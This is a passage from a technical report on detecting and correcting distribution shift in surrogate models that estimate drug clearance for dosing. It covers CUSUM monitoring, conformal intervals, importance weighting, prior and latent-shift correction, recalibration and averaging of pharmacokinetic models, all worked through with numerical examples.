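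For example, suppose the new hospital's patients have an average clearance of 8 L/h, but its assay reads 3 L/h too low. The readings then have a mean of 5 L/h and a standard deviation of 1.41 L/h, exactly as in training. The surrogate's estimates also average 5 L/h, which is 3 L/h too low. A patient with a clearance of 8 L/h and a reading of 5 L/h would get 2,500 mg instead of 4,000 mg, so their exposure would be 38% below target.

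Treatment can hide a difference between patients without the coincidence it would take for an assay error to cancel that difference exactly. Clinicians adjust tacrolimus doses until the trough reaches its target, so two hospitals can have similar troughs even if their patients clear the drug at very different rates. A monitor that checked only troughs would miss this difference, but could detect it if it also checked doses.

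Even when the readings change, they don't show whether the estimates have become less accurate or in which direction they are wrong. If the average reading is 8 L/h, clearance may average 8, which would make the surrogate's estimates 1.5 L/h too low. Clearance may instead still average 5 while the assay reads 3 L/h too high, which would make the estimates 1.5 L/h too high. The change could also be a covariate shift that leaves the estimates as accurate as before.

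Methods for detecting falling accuracy without reference measurements therefore have to assume something about the shift. D3M's guarantees depend on such assumptions. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) points out that other methods assume the model's stated probabilities are still correct, which is often what is in doubt.

### Comparing estimates with later measurements

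With reference measurements, the hospital can monitor the error directly. In the clearance example, the reference minus the estimate averages zero in the original hospital, with a standard deviation of 0.71 L/h. In the new one it averages 1.5. A cumulative sum chart (CUSUM) adds up such differences until they become too large to be chance. For each new reference, with r as the difference divided by 0.71, the software updates

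S = max(0, S + r − 0.5)

and raises an alarm when S exceeds 5. Subtracting 0.5 stops small random differences from building up. If nothing has changed, this gives about one false alarm per 900 references. In the new hospital, S grows by about 1.6 per reference, so an alarm comes after about four. In the hospital whose assay hides the shift, it would take only about two. A second chart, with the sign of r reversed, is needed for estimates that are too high.

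The delay depends on how often staff take references. If one patient in 20 has a full blood profile and the alarm needs four references, about 80 patients are treated before it sounds. References can also arrive too late. In *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026), a classifier's precision (the share of its positive predictions that were correct) fell from 0.78 to below 0.70. Monitors on the inputs gave no reliable signal. A monitor that used the true outcomes worked when they arrived immediately, but when they arrived a month late, it raised no alarm during the simulation of about 34 days. Dosing has an advantage because the laboratory often measures the next trough within days, and the software can compare it with its prediction.

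Choosing the threshold is difficult even with simulated drift. *KAISEN* (2026) ran CUSUM charts on clinical risk models 48 times, with 16 runs for each of three random seeds. With the alarm threshold set at six standard deviations, the charts detected the drift in 40 runs, missed it in eight, and raised 27 false alarms. One seed accounted for all the false alarms and another for seven of the eight misses. *KAISEN* recommends no default threshold, because the right one depends on the hospital's data and on how harmful a delay would be compared with the burden of reviewing false alarms.

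The patients with references also have to be representative. If doctors order full profiles mainly when a dose seems not to be working, the errors in those patients will be larger than in everyone else. A hospital can avoid this by choosing some patients at random. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring* shows how to get a better estimate of the error from a small random sample. The software uses a model to guess the error for every patient, then measures how far off the guesses are on average in the few patients with references, and corrects the overall average by that amount.

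The reference used to check a surrogate can also depend on that surrogate. In radiotherapy, software outlines organs on scans and clinicians correct the outlines. If clinicians come to trust the software and stop correcting it, its measured error falls although its outlines are no better. *Statistical process control for performance monitoring and continuous quality assurance* applied control charts to outlines in one department. The charts detected a lasting shift for one bone, the humerus, but no other change that could be linked to a shift in the data or to overtrust in the software.

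### Conformal prediction intervals

Another use of reference measurements is to attach an honest margin of error to each estimate. Conformal prediction does this for any model, however it works inside. In the simplest version:

1. The developer sets aside n patients with reference measurements who played no part in training. These are the calibration patients.
2. For each of them, the software calculates the size of the error, ignoring its sign.
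3. It sorts the errors and finds the one at rank 0.9 × (n + 1), rounded up. Call this error q.
4. For each new patient, it gives the interval from the estimate minus q to the estimate plus q.

With 99 calibration patients, q is the 90th smallest error. Suppose the new patient is exchangeable with them, meaning that every order of the 100 patients is equally probable. Then the new patient's error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, so it has at least a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest. This guarantee holds even if the model is poor, although the intervals will be wide.

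A distribution shift breaks exchangeability. In the clearance example, q would be about 1.16 L/h. In the new hospital, the intervals would be just as narrow but would contain the true clearance for only 32% of patients.

Tests on real data show the same problem. Gustafsson and colleagues found that most methods' 90% intervals, including conformal ones, contained the true value in only 55% to 70% of cases when tissue images came from other hospitals. Conformal intervals can still be useful after a shift, even though their coverage is no longer guaranteed. Moulaeifard and colleagues scored intervals by their width plus a penalty for each miss, so lower scores are better. On the new blood-pressure data, conformal adjustment improved the ensemble's score from 99.6 to 89.1, but this was still much worse than its 62.2 on the original data.

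For covariate shift, a weighted version restores the guarantee. Each calibration patient gets the weight

w(x) = p_new(x) / p_old(x)

so patients who resemble the new population count for more. The new patient gets a weight as well, with an error that the software treats as infinite because nobody knows it. The software then takes q as the smallest error at which the accumulated weight reaches 90% of the total.

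To calculate the weights, the hospital must know how common each proxy value is in both populations. It can estimate this from proxies alone, but the estimate is poor where calibration patients are scarce. In the clearance example, a calibration patient with a reading of 8 would count 90 times as much as one with a reading of 5. If a new patient's weight exceeds 10% of the total, that patient's interval becomes infinitely wide. With 99 calibration patients, this would happen for about half of the new group.

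The weighted version also assumes that p(H|X) has not changed, but the prior shift in the new hospital changes it. Weighting would leave the finite intervals at about ±1.16 L/h, because errors in the original hospital have the same spread at every reading. Most of these intervals would still miss the true value. *A Generalizable and Interpretable Framework for Molecular Subtype Classification* reports a similar result for a pancreatic cancer classifier. On patients from another cohort, prediction sets designed for 95% coverage achieved about 85%, with or without weighting.

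### Good coverage on average, poor coverage in one group

The conformal guarantee covers the average patient, so it can hold exactly while one group does badly. Suppose 10% of a hospital's patients have severe burns and an average clearance of 8 L/h, and the other 90% resemble the surrogate's training patients. The calibration patients have the same mix, so nothing has shifted since calibration. The 90% interval is then about ±1.4 L/h. It contains the true clearance for 95% of the ordinary patients but only 44% of the burns patients, and

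0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 44% ≈ 90%

A hospital that checked only the overall figure would find nothing wrong.

Calibrating the two groups separately gives both 90% coverage and widens the interval for burns patients to about ±2.4 L/h. However, someone has to identify the group in advance and collect enough reference measurements from it. A finite 90% interval requires at least nine calibration patients, and with only nine, its width depends on the single largest error. The estimate itself is also still 1.5 L/h too low.

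### Real patients that the simulator could not produce

Developers who train a network on simulated patients also need to know whether real patients resemble the simulated ones. *Robust Amortized Simulation-Based Inference via Learned Error Models* (2025) defines a simulator as misspecified if no choice of its parameters reproduces the distribution of the real data. With conventional fitting, an analyst may notice that the best curve misses the blood samples, but a network returns an estimate whether or not the simulator matches the data. *BayesFlow 2* (2026), a paper on a software library for such networks, warns that when the simulator is misspecified, the network's estimate may differ even from the Bayesian estimate based on the simulator's own equations, and its stated uncertainty becomes hard to interpret.

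One check, from *Detecting Model Misspecification in Amortized Bayesian Inference with Neural Networks* (2024), compresses each patient's data into a few summary numbers. During training, an extra term in the loss pushes simulated patients' summaries towards a simple known distribution, such as a normal one. If a real patient's summary falls far outside that distribution, the software flags the patient.

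Suppose the simulator assumes that patients take every dose. If a patient forgets the morning tablet on the day of the test, the concentration falls over the next three hours instead of rising. No simulated patient has a curve like that, so the check should flag it. If the patient instead forgets the tablet the evening before, the curve resembles that of a simulated patient who eliminates the drug quickly, so the check does not flag it.

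The software can also put the network's estimates of clearance, volume and absorption back into the equations and compare the resulting curve with the measured concentrations. This check works only when there are more samples than parameters. With three samples and three parameters, even the wrong equations can often match every sample. The check also can't detect saturable elimination from samples at a single dose.

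A flag can appear even when the equations are right. *Robust Amortized Bayesian Inference with Self-Consistency Losses on Unlabeled Data* (2025) notes that gaps can also arise because the simulations cover too little. If the simulated patients weighed 50 to 100 kg, for instance, the software might flag a 120 kg patient whom the equations describe well. Developers can test for this by simulating heavier patients and retraining the network. If the flag remains, the equations or the data are the more likely cause.

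## What can be corrected without new reference measurements?

A hospital that detects a shift usually has plenty of proxy readings from its new patients but no reference measurements. Several methods correct a surrogate using only these unlabelled data. Each assumes that some part of the relationship between H and X has stayed the same. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018) point out in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* that the task is impossible without such an assumption.

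### Weighting the training patients

Importance weighting assumes covariate shift, so p(H|X) stays the same. The developer retrains the surrogate on the old patients but gives each one the weight

w(x) = p_new(x) / p_old(x)

which is the same weight that conformal prediction uses. Training then minimises Σ w(xᵢ) (f(xᵢ) − hᵢ)², where f(x) is the surrogate's estimate. To see why this works, write L(x) for the average squared error among patients with reading x. Because p(H|X) is the same in both hospitals, so is L(x), and

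∫ w(x) L(x) p_old(x) dx = ∫ L(x) p_new(x) dx

The weighted error in the old patients therefore equals the ordinary error in the new ones. Lipton and colleagues credit the idea to a 2000 paper by Shimodaira.

Weighting helps most when the model is too simple to be right everywhere. A straight line cannot match a curved relationship at every reading, but weighting improves its fit where the new patients' readings fall. Weighting does not improve a model that already returns the correct average at every reading.

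The cost is a smaller effective sample. The weights average 1 over the training population, and n patients carry about as much information as

n_eff = n / (average of w²)

In the clearance example, the readings have a variance of 2, so if their mean moves by δ, the average of w² is e^(δ²/2). After a move of 1 L/h, 10,000 training patients count as about 6,100. After the move of 3 L/h, they count as about 110, because most of the weight falls on the few patients who had unusually high readings. Weighting cannot correct for new readings that never occurred in training.

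Weighting also does not correct prior shift. Training patients with a reading of 8 have an average clearance of 6.5, whatever weight they are given. The retrained surrogate would follow the same line with more uncertainty, and its estimates in the new hospital would still average 6.5.

### Replacing the old prior

Prior correction makes the opposite assumption, that p(X|H) stays the same and only the mix of hidden values has changed. The analyst first looks for the distribution of H that would produce the new readings:

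p_new(x) = ∫ p(x|h) p_new(h) dh

and then uses p_new(h) in Bayes' rule in place of the old distribution.

This is easy in the clearance example. The noise averages zero, so the average clearance must equal the average reading, 8 L/h. The readings have a variance of 2 and the noise accounts for 1 of it, so the variance of clearance is still 1. The corrected surrogate is

estimate = 8 + 0.5(x − 8)

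After the correction, the model's estimates average 8 L/h instead of 6.5, and the mean squared error falls from 2.75 to 0.5, the same as in the original hospital. A patient whose clearance and reading are both 8 L/h gets the right dose, 4,000 mg. The correction doesn't need many patients. With 50 patients, the average reading has a standard error of 0.2 L/h, and only half of that error reaches the estimates.

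Lipton and colleagues developed a version for classifiers, which they call black box shift estimation. It uses the classifier's confusion matrix, which records how often the classifier gives each answer for each true class. If p(X|H) hasn't changed, these rates haven't changed either, so

share of each answer in the new data = Σ (rate of that answer in a class) × (new share of that class)

The analyst uses the old labelled data to estimate the rates at which the model gives each answer for each true class, and the new unlabelled data to measure the share of each answer. The analyst then inverts the matrix of rates to solve for the new class shares.

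In the earlier tacrolimus example, 80% of fast eliminators and 20% of slow ones had a low trough. Suppose a classifier labels every patient with a low trough as fast, and in a new hospital it labels 56% of patients that way. If q is the true share of fast eliminators, then

0.56 = 0.8q + 0.2(1 − q)

and q is 0.6. In the old hospital the share was 0.2, so the odds that a given patient is fast should now count fast eliminators 3 times as much as before (0.6/0.2) and slow ones half as much (0.4/0.8). For a patient with a low trough, the probability rises from 50% to 86%, as it should.

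The classifier can be inaccurate or biased as long as its answers differ enough between classes. In this example, 100 new patients give q a standard error of about 0.08. If the classifier labelled 55% of fast eliminators and 45% of slow ones as fast, the standard error would be about 0.5, and the estimate would be useless. If the two rates were equal, the equation would have no unique solution.

The method also requires every class to appear in the training data. Suppose the share of fast eliminators is still 20%, but 10% of the new hospital's patients missed a dose and all of them have low troughs. The classifier would then label about 39% of patients as fast, and the equation would give q as 31% instead of 20%.

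### Two explanations for the same readings

Prior correction worked in the clearance example because the patients had changed. An instrument that read 3 L/h too high would have produced the same distribution of readings, so we can't tell from the unlabelled data whether the patients or the instrument changed.

A third possibility is covariate shift. If doctors refer patients to the hospital because of a high reading, and the surrogate uses that same reading, the old line still holds, even though noise will have raised many of the readings.

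The table shows the average error, in L/h, for each explanation and each response.

| Why the readings rose | True average clearance | No correction | Prior correction | Subtracting 3 from each reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients changed | 8 | −1.5 | 0 | −3 |
| Instrument reads 3 too high | 5 | +1.5 | +3 | 0 |
| Doctors selected high readings | 6.5 | 0 | +1.5 | −1.5 |

Each response is right under one explanation and wrong under the other two. If the instrument is at fault, prior correction doubles the error. A patient with a clearance of 5 and a reading of 8 would get 4,000 mg instead of the correct 2,500 mg, and exposure would be 60% above target, compared with 30% without the correction.

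The hospital therefore needs to be fairly confident before it corrects anything. Suppose it has ruled out selection, and the probability that the patients changed is P. The average squared bias is 2.25 without a correction and 9(1 − P) with prior correction, so prior correction is better only if P is above 75%. If P is 50%, leaving the surrogate uncorrected is the best of the three responses.

More readings of the same kind can't raise P, but other information can. A jump in the readings on the day the laboratory replaced its analyser suggests that the instrument changed, while a gradual rise after a burns unit opened suggests that the patient population did. A few reference measurements would be more direct evidence.

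### When the mix of a hidden group changes

Sometimes p(H|X) and p(X|H) both change because a third factor affects both H and X. Frail patients, for example, often have worse kidney function, and they produce less creatinine at the same GFR because they have less muscle. If a hospital has a higher proportion of frail patients than the training data, both distributions change, and neither importance weighting nor prior correction is valid.

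Tsai, Pfohl and colleagues (2024) address this problem, called latent shift, in *Proxy Methods for Domain Adaptation*. They assume that everything works the same way within each hidden group and that only the mix of groups differs between hospitals. Their method needs a further proxy W for the group, such as a grip-strength test, which staff must record in the new hospital too. One version requires labelled data from several training hospitals. Another instead uses "concepts", recorded variables that link X to the outcome, such as the clinical features a doctor reads from an X-ray.

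The version for several hospitals uses a bridge function, like the one for hidden confounders in treatment selection. The analyst looks for a function b that satisfies, in every training hospital,

E[H | x] = Σ b(w, x) p(w | x)

where the sum runs over the values of W. For example, suppose that among patients with one particular creatinine reading, GFR averages 50 in frail patients and 80 in the rest. A weak grip occurs in 80% of the frail patients and 20% of the others. In one training hospital, 32% of the patients with this reading have a weak grip, and their average GFR as a group, including those with a strong grip, is 74. In a second hospital the figures are 44% and 68. The analyst solves

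0.32 b(weak) + 0.68 b(strong) = 74

0.44 b(weak) + 0.56 b(strong) = 68

and gets 40 for a weak grip and 90 for a strong one. In the new hospital, 56% have a weak grip, so the estimate is 0.56 × 40 + 0.44 × 90 = 62. This is correct, because 60% of those patients are frail and 0.6 × 50 + 0.4 × 80 is also 62. A surrogate from the first hospital would have returned 74. Nobody had to measure frailty or even know that it was the hidden factor. But 40 and 90 are not estimates for patients with a weak or strong grip. They only give the right average for everyone with that creatinine reading.

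The method requires a condition called completeness, which means that any difference in the hidden factor must show up in the recorded data. The condition fails if grip strength is the same in frail and other patients. It also fails if both training hospitals have the same share of frail patients, because the two equations are then identical.

Tsai and colleagues show that if the number of hidden groups is finite, the analyst needs at least as many training hospitals as groups, and W must have at least as many values as there are groups. If the hidden factor varies continuously, no finite number of hospitals is enough in general. They construct an example in which a bridge function fits every training hospital exactly but fails in a new one. More hospitals should still reduce the error if the relationships are smooth.

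### Imperfect proxies

Rahiminasab, Soumi and colleagues (2026) relax the completeness assumption in *Point-Identification of a Robust Predictor Under Latent Shift with Imperfect Proxies*. They call a proxy imperfect if it can't distinguish some values of the hidden factor, and they group values that it can't tell apart into one class. If the proxy is grip strength and arthritis weakens it exactly as frailty does, frail and arthritic patients form a single class.

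Many bridge functions may then fit the training hospitals. Rahiminasab and colleagues prove that they all give the same prediction in the new hospital, provided the training hospitals mix the classes in sufficiently different ways. The new hospital's mix is then a weighted combination of the training hospitals' mixes, so two bridge functions that agree in every training hospital must also agree in the new one. This condition is weaker than completeness because it does not require separating frail patients from arthritic ones.

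However, differences within a class must not matter for the outcome. If arthritic patients have healthier kidneys than frail ones, and the new hospital has more arthritic patients, we can't detect the difference from grip strength. The condition also requires at least as many training hospitals as classes.

The researchers simulated the hidden factor, the proxy and the outcome, although two of the five datasets used real patient or census characteristics. Their algorithm starts from the training groups and chooses which further samples to ask an expert about. Two of every five requested samples come with the outcome as well as the proxy, so the algorithm needs some reference values. The table gives the mean squared error for two of the datasets.

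| Data | Size of shift | A few outcomes, no proxies | Tsai and colleagues | Rahiminasab and colleagues | All available outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully simulated | smallest | 0.073 | 0.108 | 0.080 | 0.047 |
| Fully simulated | largest | 0.728 | 1.093 | 0.402 | 0.197 |
| Premature infants | smallest | 0.057 | 0.034 | 0.039 | 0.032 |
| Premature infants | largest | 0.086 | 0.110 | 0.067 | 0.066 |

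The new method had the smallest error of the three practical methods when the shift was large, but not when the shift was smallest. Some of its advantage over Tsai and colleagues' method probably comes from the extra outcomes. On the fully simulated data, a network that used a few outcomes and ignored the proxies also beat Tsai and colleagues' method at every size of shift.

The experiments don't test the theorem, because they used only two training groups while the proxies distinguished at least four classes, so the theorem's condition on the number of groups could not hold. The good results show that the algorithm can work outside its guarantee, at least when it has some outcomes from the new group.

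### Methods that need no extra proxy in the new hospital

A research team might measure grip strength in a training study, but a busy clinic may not. In *Scalable Out-of-Distribution Robustness in the Presence of Unobserved Confounders*, Prashant, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) describe a method that uses the extra proxy only in training:

1. A network learns to estimate each patient's probability of belonging to each hidden group from X. It learns this by predicting the extra proxy through those probabilities.
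2. A second network learns a separate prediction for each group.
3. In the new hospital, the software estimates the new share of each group from X alone, using Lipton and colleagues' method, and reweights the group predictions.

This convenience requires stronger assumptions. The hidden factor must consist of a few distinct groups, and the proxy must have at least as many categories. Each group must also include some patients whose X makes their membership nearly certain. If η is the highest such probability that every group reaches, the error in the estimated group probabilities is at most proportional to

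(1 − η) / (2η − 1)

This is about 0.01 when η is 0.99 but 2 when η is 0.6, and a value of 2 guarantees nothing. Prashant and colleagues argue that η approaches 1 as the number of informative inputs grows. A dosing surrogate with two or three blood concentrations may have too few inputs for η to be close to 1.

In one test, Prashant and colleagues predicted employment from US census records, with disability as the hidden factor. The share of people with a disability rose from 5% in the training data to 95% in the test data. Their method was right for 70.9% of people, compared with 67.0% for ordinary training and 68.9% for Tsai and colleagues' method. When they predicted long commutes, with state of residence as the hidden factor, the figures were 65.8%, 55.2% and 55.9%, respectively. But Tsai and colleagues' method needs a variable that these data lacked, so Prashant and colleagues used random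 noise in its place.

Rahiminasab and colleagues' comparison was unfair in the other direction, because their hidden factor was continuous, contrary to what Prashant and colleagues assume. At the largest shift, the error was 0.47 for Prashant and colleagues' method, 0.41 for Tsai and colleagues' method, and 0.22 for the new method. Neither paper shows which method would do better on data that suit both.

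### Wider simulated populations

Developers who simulate their training patients can prepare for some shifts by simulating a wider population. In the clearance example, widening the training population to a standard deviation of 3 L/h (so k is 0.9) lowers the mean squared error in the new hospital from 2.75 to 0.91 but raises it in the original hospital from 0.5 to 0.82. Penalizing bias during training has a similar effect.

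But a surrogate that relies more on its readings is also more vulnerable to a faulty instrument. If the patients are unchanged and the instrument reads 3 L/h too high, this surrogate's estimates average 7.7 L/h. That is 2.7 L/h too high, compared with 1.5 L/h for the original surrogate.

The developer could simulate faulty instruments too, each with its own constant error. If these errors have a standard deviation of τ, they act like extra noise in a single reading, and

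k = ω² / (ω² + σ² + τ²)

When ω and τ are both 3 and σ is still 1, k is 0.47. If the readings average 8, the estimates average 6.4, roughly halfway between the values implied by the two explanations. Simulating more kinds of patient and instrument makes the surrogate's estimates more cautious, but it doesn't show whether the patients or the instrument changed.

### Realistic noise

Simulations can include instrument errors that are predictable. *Realistic noise synthesis reduces bias and improves tissue microstructure estimation* gives an example from diffusion MRI. Scanners usually report only the size of a signal, which can't be negative, so noise raises weak signals on average. If the noise has a standard deviation of σ, the average recorded signal is 1.25σ when the true signal is zero, and about 2% too high when the true signal is 5σ. Denoising software reduces the scatter but leaves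 this upward bias.

The researchers estimated the noise from the scans themselves and built it into the training signals:

simulated signal = μ(S, σ) + e

Here S is the noiseless signal from the tissue model, and μ(S, σ) is the average signal the scanner would record. The last term, e, is random noise with the scatter that remains after denoising. For each example, the software drew noise levels from those found across the real brain scan rather than from an arbitrary range.

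They trained models on 100,000 simulated signals to estimate the same cylinder share as in the study of healthy-brain training data. Models trained with ordinary symmetric noise gave clearly biased estimates when the scans were noisy. Including the noise's upward bias in training largely removed this error, and including the remaining scatter too made the estimates more consistent. Decision trees and a neural network gave very similar results, so the noise model mattered more than the type of learner.

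The improvement depends on a good estimate of σ. When the researchers deliberately set σ 10% or 20% too low, the cylinder share came out too high, and setting it too high had the opposite effect. These errors were largest in the noisiest scans. The standard software they used tends to underestimate σ, so some bias remained.

The researchers had no true values for real brains, so they compared estimates from a single scan with estimates from the average of four. Their method gave the smallest difference. This shows that the estimates were stable when the noise changed, but not that they were correct.

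The researchers call the mismatch covariate shift, but in this report's terms it is closer to measurement shift, since the same tissue produces different signals in the simulator and the scanner. The correction works without reference measurements because physics links the bias to the noise level, which the researchers can estimate from the scan. A constant error in a clearance assay has no such link to noise, so repeated readings would show how much the assay's results scatter without revealing the error.

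The study also suggests that the choice of training tissue is not the only cause of learned models' larger bias, contrary to earlier work. Noise may well explain part of the difference between networks and conventional fitting. But it can't easily explain why, in the earlier experiment, the network trained on healthy brains had three times the bias of the one trained on evenly spread tissue, because those two networks differed in their training tissue. Developers therefore have to get both the training tissue and the noise right.

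*Trusting the Inverse* (2026) offers a way to find where a simulation needs work. For each point in a scan, its method scores whether the signal lies outside the simulated range, whether the nearest simulated signals match it poorly, and whether several different tissues could have produced it. On synthetic data, the combined reliability index had a rank correlation of −0.74 with the error, so estimates scored as less reliable tended to have larger errors. A developer could respond to the first two problems with more simulations, but the third calls for a different kind of scan.

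## How far do a few reference measurements repair the estimate?

The simplest repair is recalibration with an offset. The hospital measures the true clearance of some patients, subtracts the surrogate's estimate from each measurement, and adds the average difference to every later estimate.

In the clearance example, these differences have a mean of 1.5 L/h in the new hospital and a standard deviation of 0.71. With 20 patients, the offset has a standard error of 0.71/√20, or about 0.16 L/h. With n patients, the mean squared error after the correction is

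0.5 + 0.5/n

Without correction, the estimate's error is 2.75. One reference measurement would reduce it to 1.0 on average, and 20 would reduce it to 0.53. More than 20 would reduce it very little further, because the remaining 0.5 comes from the noise in each patient's reading.

Unlabelled readings couldn't show whether the patients or the instrument had changed, but the offset corrects the bias in both cases. If the instrument reads 3 L/h too high, the average difference is −1.5 instead of +1.5, and adding it to the estimates removes the bias.

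But the references have to be independent of the old population. *Machine-learning prediction of pre-dose pharmacokinetics optimizes initial vancomycin dosing* used Bayesian estimates from a population model as the "true" clearances, because nobody could observe the real ones. Suppose the new hospital used such estimates as references, each based on one reading and the old average of 5 L/h. They would average 6.5 L/h, the same as the surrogate's estimates, so the offset would be zero and the hospital would conclude that nothing was wrong.

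### When the slope has to change

An offset is enough if the average patient has changed or the instrument has a constant error. If the spread of patients has changed, or the instrument's error grows with the reading, the correction also needs a slope:

corrected estimate = a + b × estimate

Suppose clearance in the new hospital averages 8 L/h with a standard deviation of 2 instead of 1. The readings should now get more weight, so k should be 0.8 instead of 0.5. If we correct the estimate with only an offset, a patient with a reading of 4 gets an estimate of 6. The best estimate is 4.8, so the dose is 25% too high. Fitting a line to paired data would give b = 1.6 and a = −2.4 on average, which corrects this.

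A slope is harder to estimate than an offset. The table shows the expected mean squared error in the new hospital.

| Spread of clearance | No correction | Offset, 5 pairs | Offset and slope, 5 pairs | Offset, 20 pairs | Offset and slope, 20 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as in training (1 L/h) | 2.75 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.53 | 0.56 |
| Wider (2 L/h) | 3.50 | 1.50 | 1.44 | 1.31 | 0.89 |

With five pairs, fitting a slope makes the estimate worse unless the spread has really changed, and even then the improvement is tiny. With 20 pairs, fitting a slope does little harm if the spread hasn't changed and helps a lot if it has.

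With more reference measurements, the correction can depend on the patient's characteristics. *Hybrid mechanistic–machine learning PK/PD models with digital biomarkers* describes a team that trained boosted trees and a regression model to predict the error in Bayesian clearance estimates, then subtracted the predicted error. A hospital can also re-estimate the population model on local data. *Implementing Vancomycin Population Pharmacokinetic Models* cites work in which this reduced prediction error in children by 2% to 13%.

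### From the group to one patient

Recalibration removes the error that patients share. In the new hospital, a patient with a clearance of 10 L/h would still get an average estimate of 9 after a perfect offset, and an exposure 10% below target. Correcting that error takes information about that patient, usually from drug levels during treatment. Bayesian dosing software uses them as follows:

1. Before any sample, it uses the prior, which is the typical clearance for someone with the patient's recorded characteristics and the spread around it.
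2. When a level arrives, it raises the clearance if the level is lower than predicted and lowers it if the level is higher, within the limits set by the penalty for leaving the typical patient.
3. It calculates the next dose from the new estimate, and repeats the process with all the samples when another level arrives.

In the simple normal case, the estimate after n levels is

m + kₙ(x̄ − m), with kₙ = nω² / (nω² + σ²)

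where x̄ is the average clearance that the levels suggest. If each level is as noisy as a reading in the clearance example, the prior's share of the estimate is a half after one level, a third after two and a fifth after four. For a patient with a clearance of 8 and a prior centred on 5, the average estimate rises from 5 to 6.5, 7.0 and 7.4. Doses based on those values would leave exposure 38%, 19%, 13% and 8% below target.

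Recalibrating the prior to an average of 8 would make the first dose right for this patient, before any sample is taken. Group references therefore matter most at the start of treatment, when a wrong prior has the most influence, and the patient's own levels matter more later.

### Why a wrong equation survives

More measured levels reduce the influence of a wrong prior, but the software can only adjust the parameters of the equation it has. *Bayesian model-guided antimicrobial therapy in pediatrics* gives vancomycin as an example. After a dose, the concentration falls quickly while the drug spreads into the tissues, then more slowly as the body eliminates it. A two-compartment model describes this best, but many published models have only one compartment because their developers had too few samples per patient to see both phases.

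Suppose a drug's true concentration, in mg/L, is

C(t) = 30e^(−t) + 20e^(−0.1t)

with t in hours. It is 29.1 after one hour and 6.0 after 12. A one-compartment curve can pass exactly through both points, with an elimination rate of 0.143 per hour. But this curve is 29% too high at six hours and 40% too low at 24. If nurses always take samples at one and 12 hours, the software will fit them perfectly every time and become more and more certain of the wrong curve. A single sample at six hours would reveal the error. The linear model in the infusion example has the same weakness, because more levels at one infusion rate would not correct it.

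### Flattening the prior

If the prior is wrong, the software can multiply the penalty for departing from the typical patient, η²/ω², by a weight below 1, which pharmacologists call flattening the prior. In the clearance example, this reduces the error at the new hospital but increases it at the original one, as does training on a wider simulated population.

Tong, Hughes and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing two-sample log-linear exposure estimation with Bayesian model-informed precision dosing of tobramycin*, tested it on 70 courses of the antibiotic tobramycin in 50 adults with cystic fibrosis at a Boston hospital. They compared two published population models, one built on Australian patients and one on European patients, with a simple method that has no prior. The simple method draws a curve through two levels, and its elimination rate is

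k = ln(C₁/C₂) / (t₂ − t₁)

It predicted 75.7% of later peak levels to within 20%, compared with 50.7% for the Australian model and 47.1% for the European one. When the researchers cut the prior's weight to a tenth, the Australian model reached 71.0% and the European one 78.3%. They tried several weights on the same patients, so these two percentages may be somewhat too high. Some of the researchers work for InsightRX, which makes the dosing software that held the data.

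In a simulation, Tong and colleagues generated patients from one of the models and estimated their exposure with the other, so the estimating model was always wrong. Flattening the prior by halving its weight raised the share of estimates within 20% from 45.3% to 48.0% when the Australian model generated the patients, but lowered it from 56.3% to 51.7% when the European model did. Flattening also worsened estimates when the same model generated the patients and estimated their exposure.

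One possible improvement is to flatten the prior only for patients it fits badly. Klose, Thoma and colleagues, in *Machine learning-driven flattening of model priors*, trained a classifier to choose these patients and simulated its effect for five drugs. Predictions improved for vancomycin, as earlier research had found, but results for meropenem, methotrexate, infliximab and tacrolimus were mixed, and some measures got worse. The classifier's precision was 72% for vancomycin but only 26% for meropenem. A hospital therefore needs to test flattening for each drug and model, which again requires local reference data.

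### Averaging several models

Another remedy is to combine the predictions of several published models. If one model predicts 20% too high and another 20% too low, their average is right. But averaging can't remove an error that all the models share. The 17 tacrolimus models shared such an error in heart transplant patients taking azole antifungals.

van Os, O'Jeanson and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning-Based Model Selection and Averaging Outperform Single-Model Approaches*, combined six vancomycin models before any blood sample was available. They used records of 343,636 patients from 156 American centres. For each patient, boosted trees used age, weight, height, sex and creatinine to estimate the probability Pₘ that model m would predict the first level to within 80% to 125% of its true value. The combined prediction was

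Σ Pₘ × predictionₘ / Σ Pₘ

Used alone, the best of the six models predicted 49.4% of levels within that range and the worst predicted 35.8%. The weighted average beat every single model and the plain average, and had no systematic bias. Using only the top-ranked model for each patient also worked well, while using the lowest-ranked one did worse than the worst single model. Training used about 240,000 patients, and the test patients came from the same dataset. A hospital with 20 references could use the finished tool but would still have to check it locally.

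Once a patient has measured drug levels, the software can weight each model by how well it predicted them. *Systematic Comparison of Hospital-Wide Standard and Model-Based Therapeutic Drug Monitoring of Vancomycin* tested this in 154 adults. Weighting by squared prediction error was the most precise of the model-based methods, but all had similar relative errors, from 24.8% to 28.1%.

The weights can also fit chance features of a small dataset. In *Subgroup-based model selection to improve the prediction of vancomycin concentrations*, a selection tool reduced error by 12% in the 148 treatment episodes used to build it and by 6% in 67 others. Its bias was slightly larger than that of the best single model. Schatz found that, in children, an algorithm often chose models that predicted well for the population over those that forecast most accurately for the individual.

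### A group average from few references

Sometimes a hospital wants to know only about the group, for instance to set a standard starting dose for a new unit. Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, combines many surrogate estimates with a few references. With N patients who have only proxies and n who also have references, the average clearance is

(1/N) Σ f(xᵢ) + (1/n) Σ (hⱼ − f(xⱼ))

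The first term is the surrogate's average, and the second is its average error among the patients with reference measurements. With 1,000 patients and 20 references in the new hospital, the terms average 6.5 and 1.5 L/h, which add up to the correct 8 L/h.

The standard error is about 0.16, compared with 0.22 for the average of the 20 references alone. Without the surrogate, the hospital would need 39 references for the same precision. The surrogate helps because its errors vary less than clearance does. If they varied more, the references alone would give a better estimate.

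The correction is the same for everyone, so it doesn't change how much the errors differ between patients. If those errors cancel out, the group average can be accurate even though every individual dose is wrong.

### Borrowing from earlier shifts

A new hospital may have no reference measurements, while other hospitals that adopted the same surrogate have already checked it. The 2026 method by Wilkins-Reeves and colleagues uses these earlier checks to estimate how wrong a group average might be. It treats the surrogate's bias at each hospital as a random draw from a normal distribution with mean ρ and variance γ².

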